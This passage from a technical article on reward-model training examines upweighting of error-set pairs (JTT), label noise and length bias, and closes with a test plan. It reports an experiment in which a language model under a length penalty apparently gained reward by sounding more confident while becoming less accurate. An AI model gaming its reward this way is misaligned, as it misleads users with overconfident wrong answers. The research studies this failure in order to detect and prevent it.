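λ(1 − σ(m)) ≈ λe^−m = e^−(m − log λ)

Upweighting a pair has about the same effect as lowering its margin by log λ, or 1.8 points for λ = 6. That shift matters a great deal when margins are around 2. A network that can fit every training example can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, and once the margins reach 20, a shift of 1.8 points matters little. In linear models, this process leads to the same decision boundary whatever the weights.

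A penalty on large parameters limits this growth, and it restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. One type of network also remained sensitive to the weights until Byrd and Lipton removed its batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps.

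Most reward models stop training early enough for the weight λ to matter. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the results with more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. λ should have nearly its full effect on a reward model trained for one pass, including the damage from upweighting wrong labels.

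JTT upweights error-set pairs by copying them. With λ = 6, the final model trains on each of these pairs six times per pass, so it has more chance to memorise their labels. In the 10,000-pair example, the copies also expand the training set to 29,000 pairs, nearly tripling the number of updates. Multiplying the loss by λ instead avoids the repetition but makes individual updates larger. Either way, a fair comparison with λ = 1 needs the same number of updates.

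Seeing no effect from changing λ isn't evidence of safety. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class and found that the weights still had little influence as long as the network could fit the training data. A reward model trained for many passes could look equally insensitive to λ because it has memorised the wrong labels. Unlike weighting, removing examples had a lasting effect, so dropping some pairs outside the error set is an alternative to copying the pairs inside it.

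### Testing the answers that a reward model selects

Accuracy on fixed pairs only indirectly measures how well a reward model serves its purpose. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that training applies the reward model to the language model's own outputs, which may differ substantially from those in a benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that higher accuracy on RewardBench was associated with better results after optimisation, but that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the experiment used ten reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between accuracy and the final result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

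Best-of-n selection needs less compute than the other test because it doesn't require training a language model. Lamparth and colleagues used it to check two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, with 64 candidate answers per prompt. One correction estimates how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's selected answers from 71.5% to 67.9%. Because selection only compares answers to the same prompt, a developer tuning λ should measure reliance on length within each prompt.

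Training a language model can expose a further problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using a Skywork reward model that stayed fixed throughout. From each score they subtracted

c × (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the experiment with c at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each. They then tested the language models on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires open answers. For TriviaQA, the models also had to state how confident they were.

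| Measure | Before training | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy remained stable. But with the strongest penalty, the model was wrong more often on open questions and stated slightly more confidence. Neither change appeared without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

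Lamparth and colleagues infer that the language model began gaining reward by sounding confident once it could no longer gain it from length. The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. They did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the change, and confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. The experiment also covers only one language model and one reward model, and it used a penalty rather than upweighting. But upweighting pairs won by the shorter response also lowers the relative score of longer ones, so it could have similar side effects.

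A proof by Lamparth and colleagues shows why a fixed test set can't rule this out. In a simplified version, answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each with the same spread. The reward model scores the sum of the three, and only quality matters. A correction removes length from the score. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, the correction changes the average answer after training by

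change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers quality, and if they tend to be worse, removing it raises quality. The fixed test set and every score on it are the same in both cases. The proof shows that such scores can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. It also assumes that the test answers differ from the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence, sycophancy and the spread of the scores alongside correctness. Halving all the scores leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β, and changing λ can also alter the spread.

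### A test plan for upweighting

A controlled test of JTT on preference pairs could vary three things: λ, the first-pass stopping point and the number of wrong labels.

1. Flip 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels at random, and keep a record of which ones.
2. Split the training pairs into halves, train a first-pass reward model on each half and use it to score the other. No pair's label then influences its own margin. Save each model after 10%, 30% and 100% of its pass, which gives three error sets for each noise level.
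3. Train final models for one pass with λ at 1, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 8, multiplying the loss instead of copying pairs and keeping the number of updates the same. Since λ = 1 needs no error set, this makes 39 combinations, or 117 runs with three seeds each.
4. At one or two settings, replace each error-set pair with a random pair whose label has the same relation to length. If the results stay the same, the first-pass errors have only helped to balance length.
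5. Choose λ once by ordinary held-out accuracy and once by length-balanced accuracy, and compare the two choices on tests of hedging, jargon and other features that played no part in the tuning.
6. For λ = 1 and the chosen values, run best-of-64 selection with two different language models. Measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the selected answers.

The main test set should contain pairs with clear answers. Three new annotators could judge 1,500 held-out pairs, split equally among pairs where the longer response was labelled better, pairs where the shorter one was, and pairs of nearly equal length. That takes 4,500 judgements, or 225 hours at three minutes each. If each annotator errs independently 20% of the time, they will agree unanimously on about 780 pairs and be wrong on about 1.5% of those.

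The reversal threshold from earlier, (1 − η)/η, gives predictions to test. If 16% of the original labels are wrong, they are as follows.

| Labels flipped on purpose | Total flip rate | λ above which correct rankings should reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 23% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 30% | 2.4 |

The values of λ in the plan fall between these thresholds. For example, λ = 3 should reverse correct rankings only at the highest noise level, while λ = 8 should do so at all three. Clear pairs probably have fewer wrong labels, so their rankings may stay correct at somewhat larger weights. Training the first-pass model for longer should reverse more correct rankings at the same λ, because more of its error set will be mislabelled.

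A fall in accuracy, compared with λ = 1, on the clear pairs of nearly equal length would show harm. Length can't help or hurt on those pairs, so a fall would mean that the model had become worse at judging content. If the fall begins at smaller weights as the number of flipped labels rises, wrong labels are the likely cause. If it appears at λ = 1.5 with no added flips, even a mild weight is too much for that dataset. Lower accuracy where the longer response is better wouldn't be enough to show harm, since some loss there is expected when the model relies less on length.
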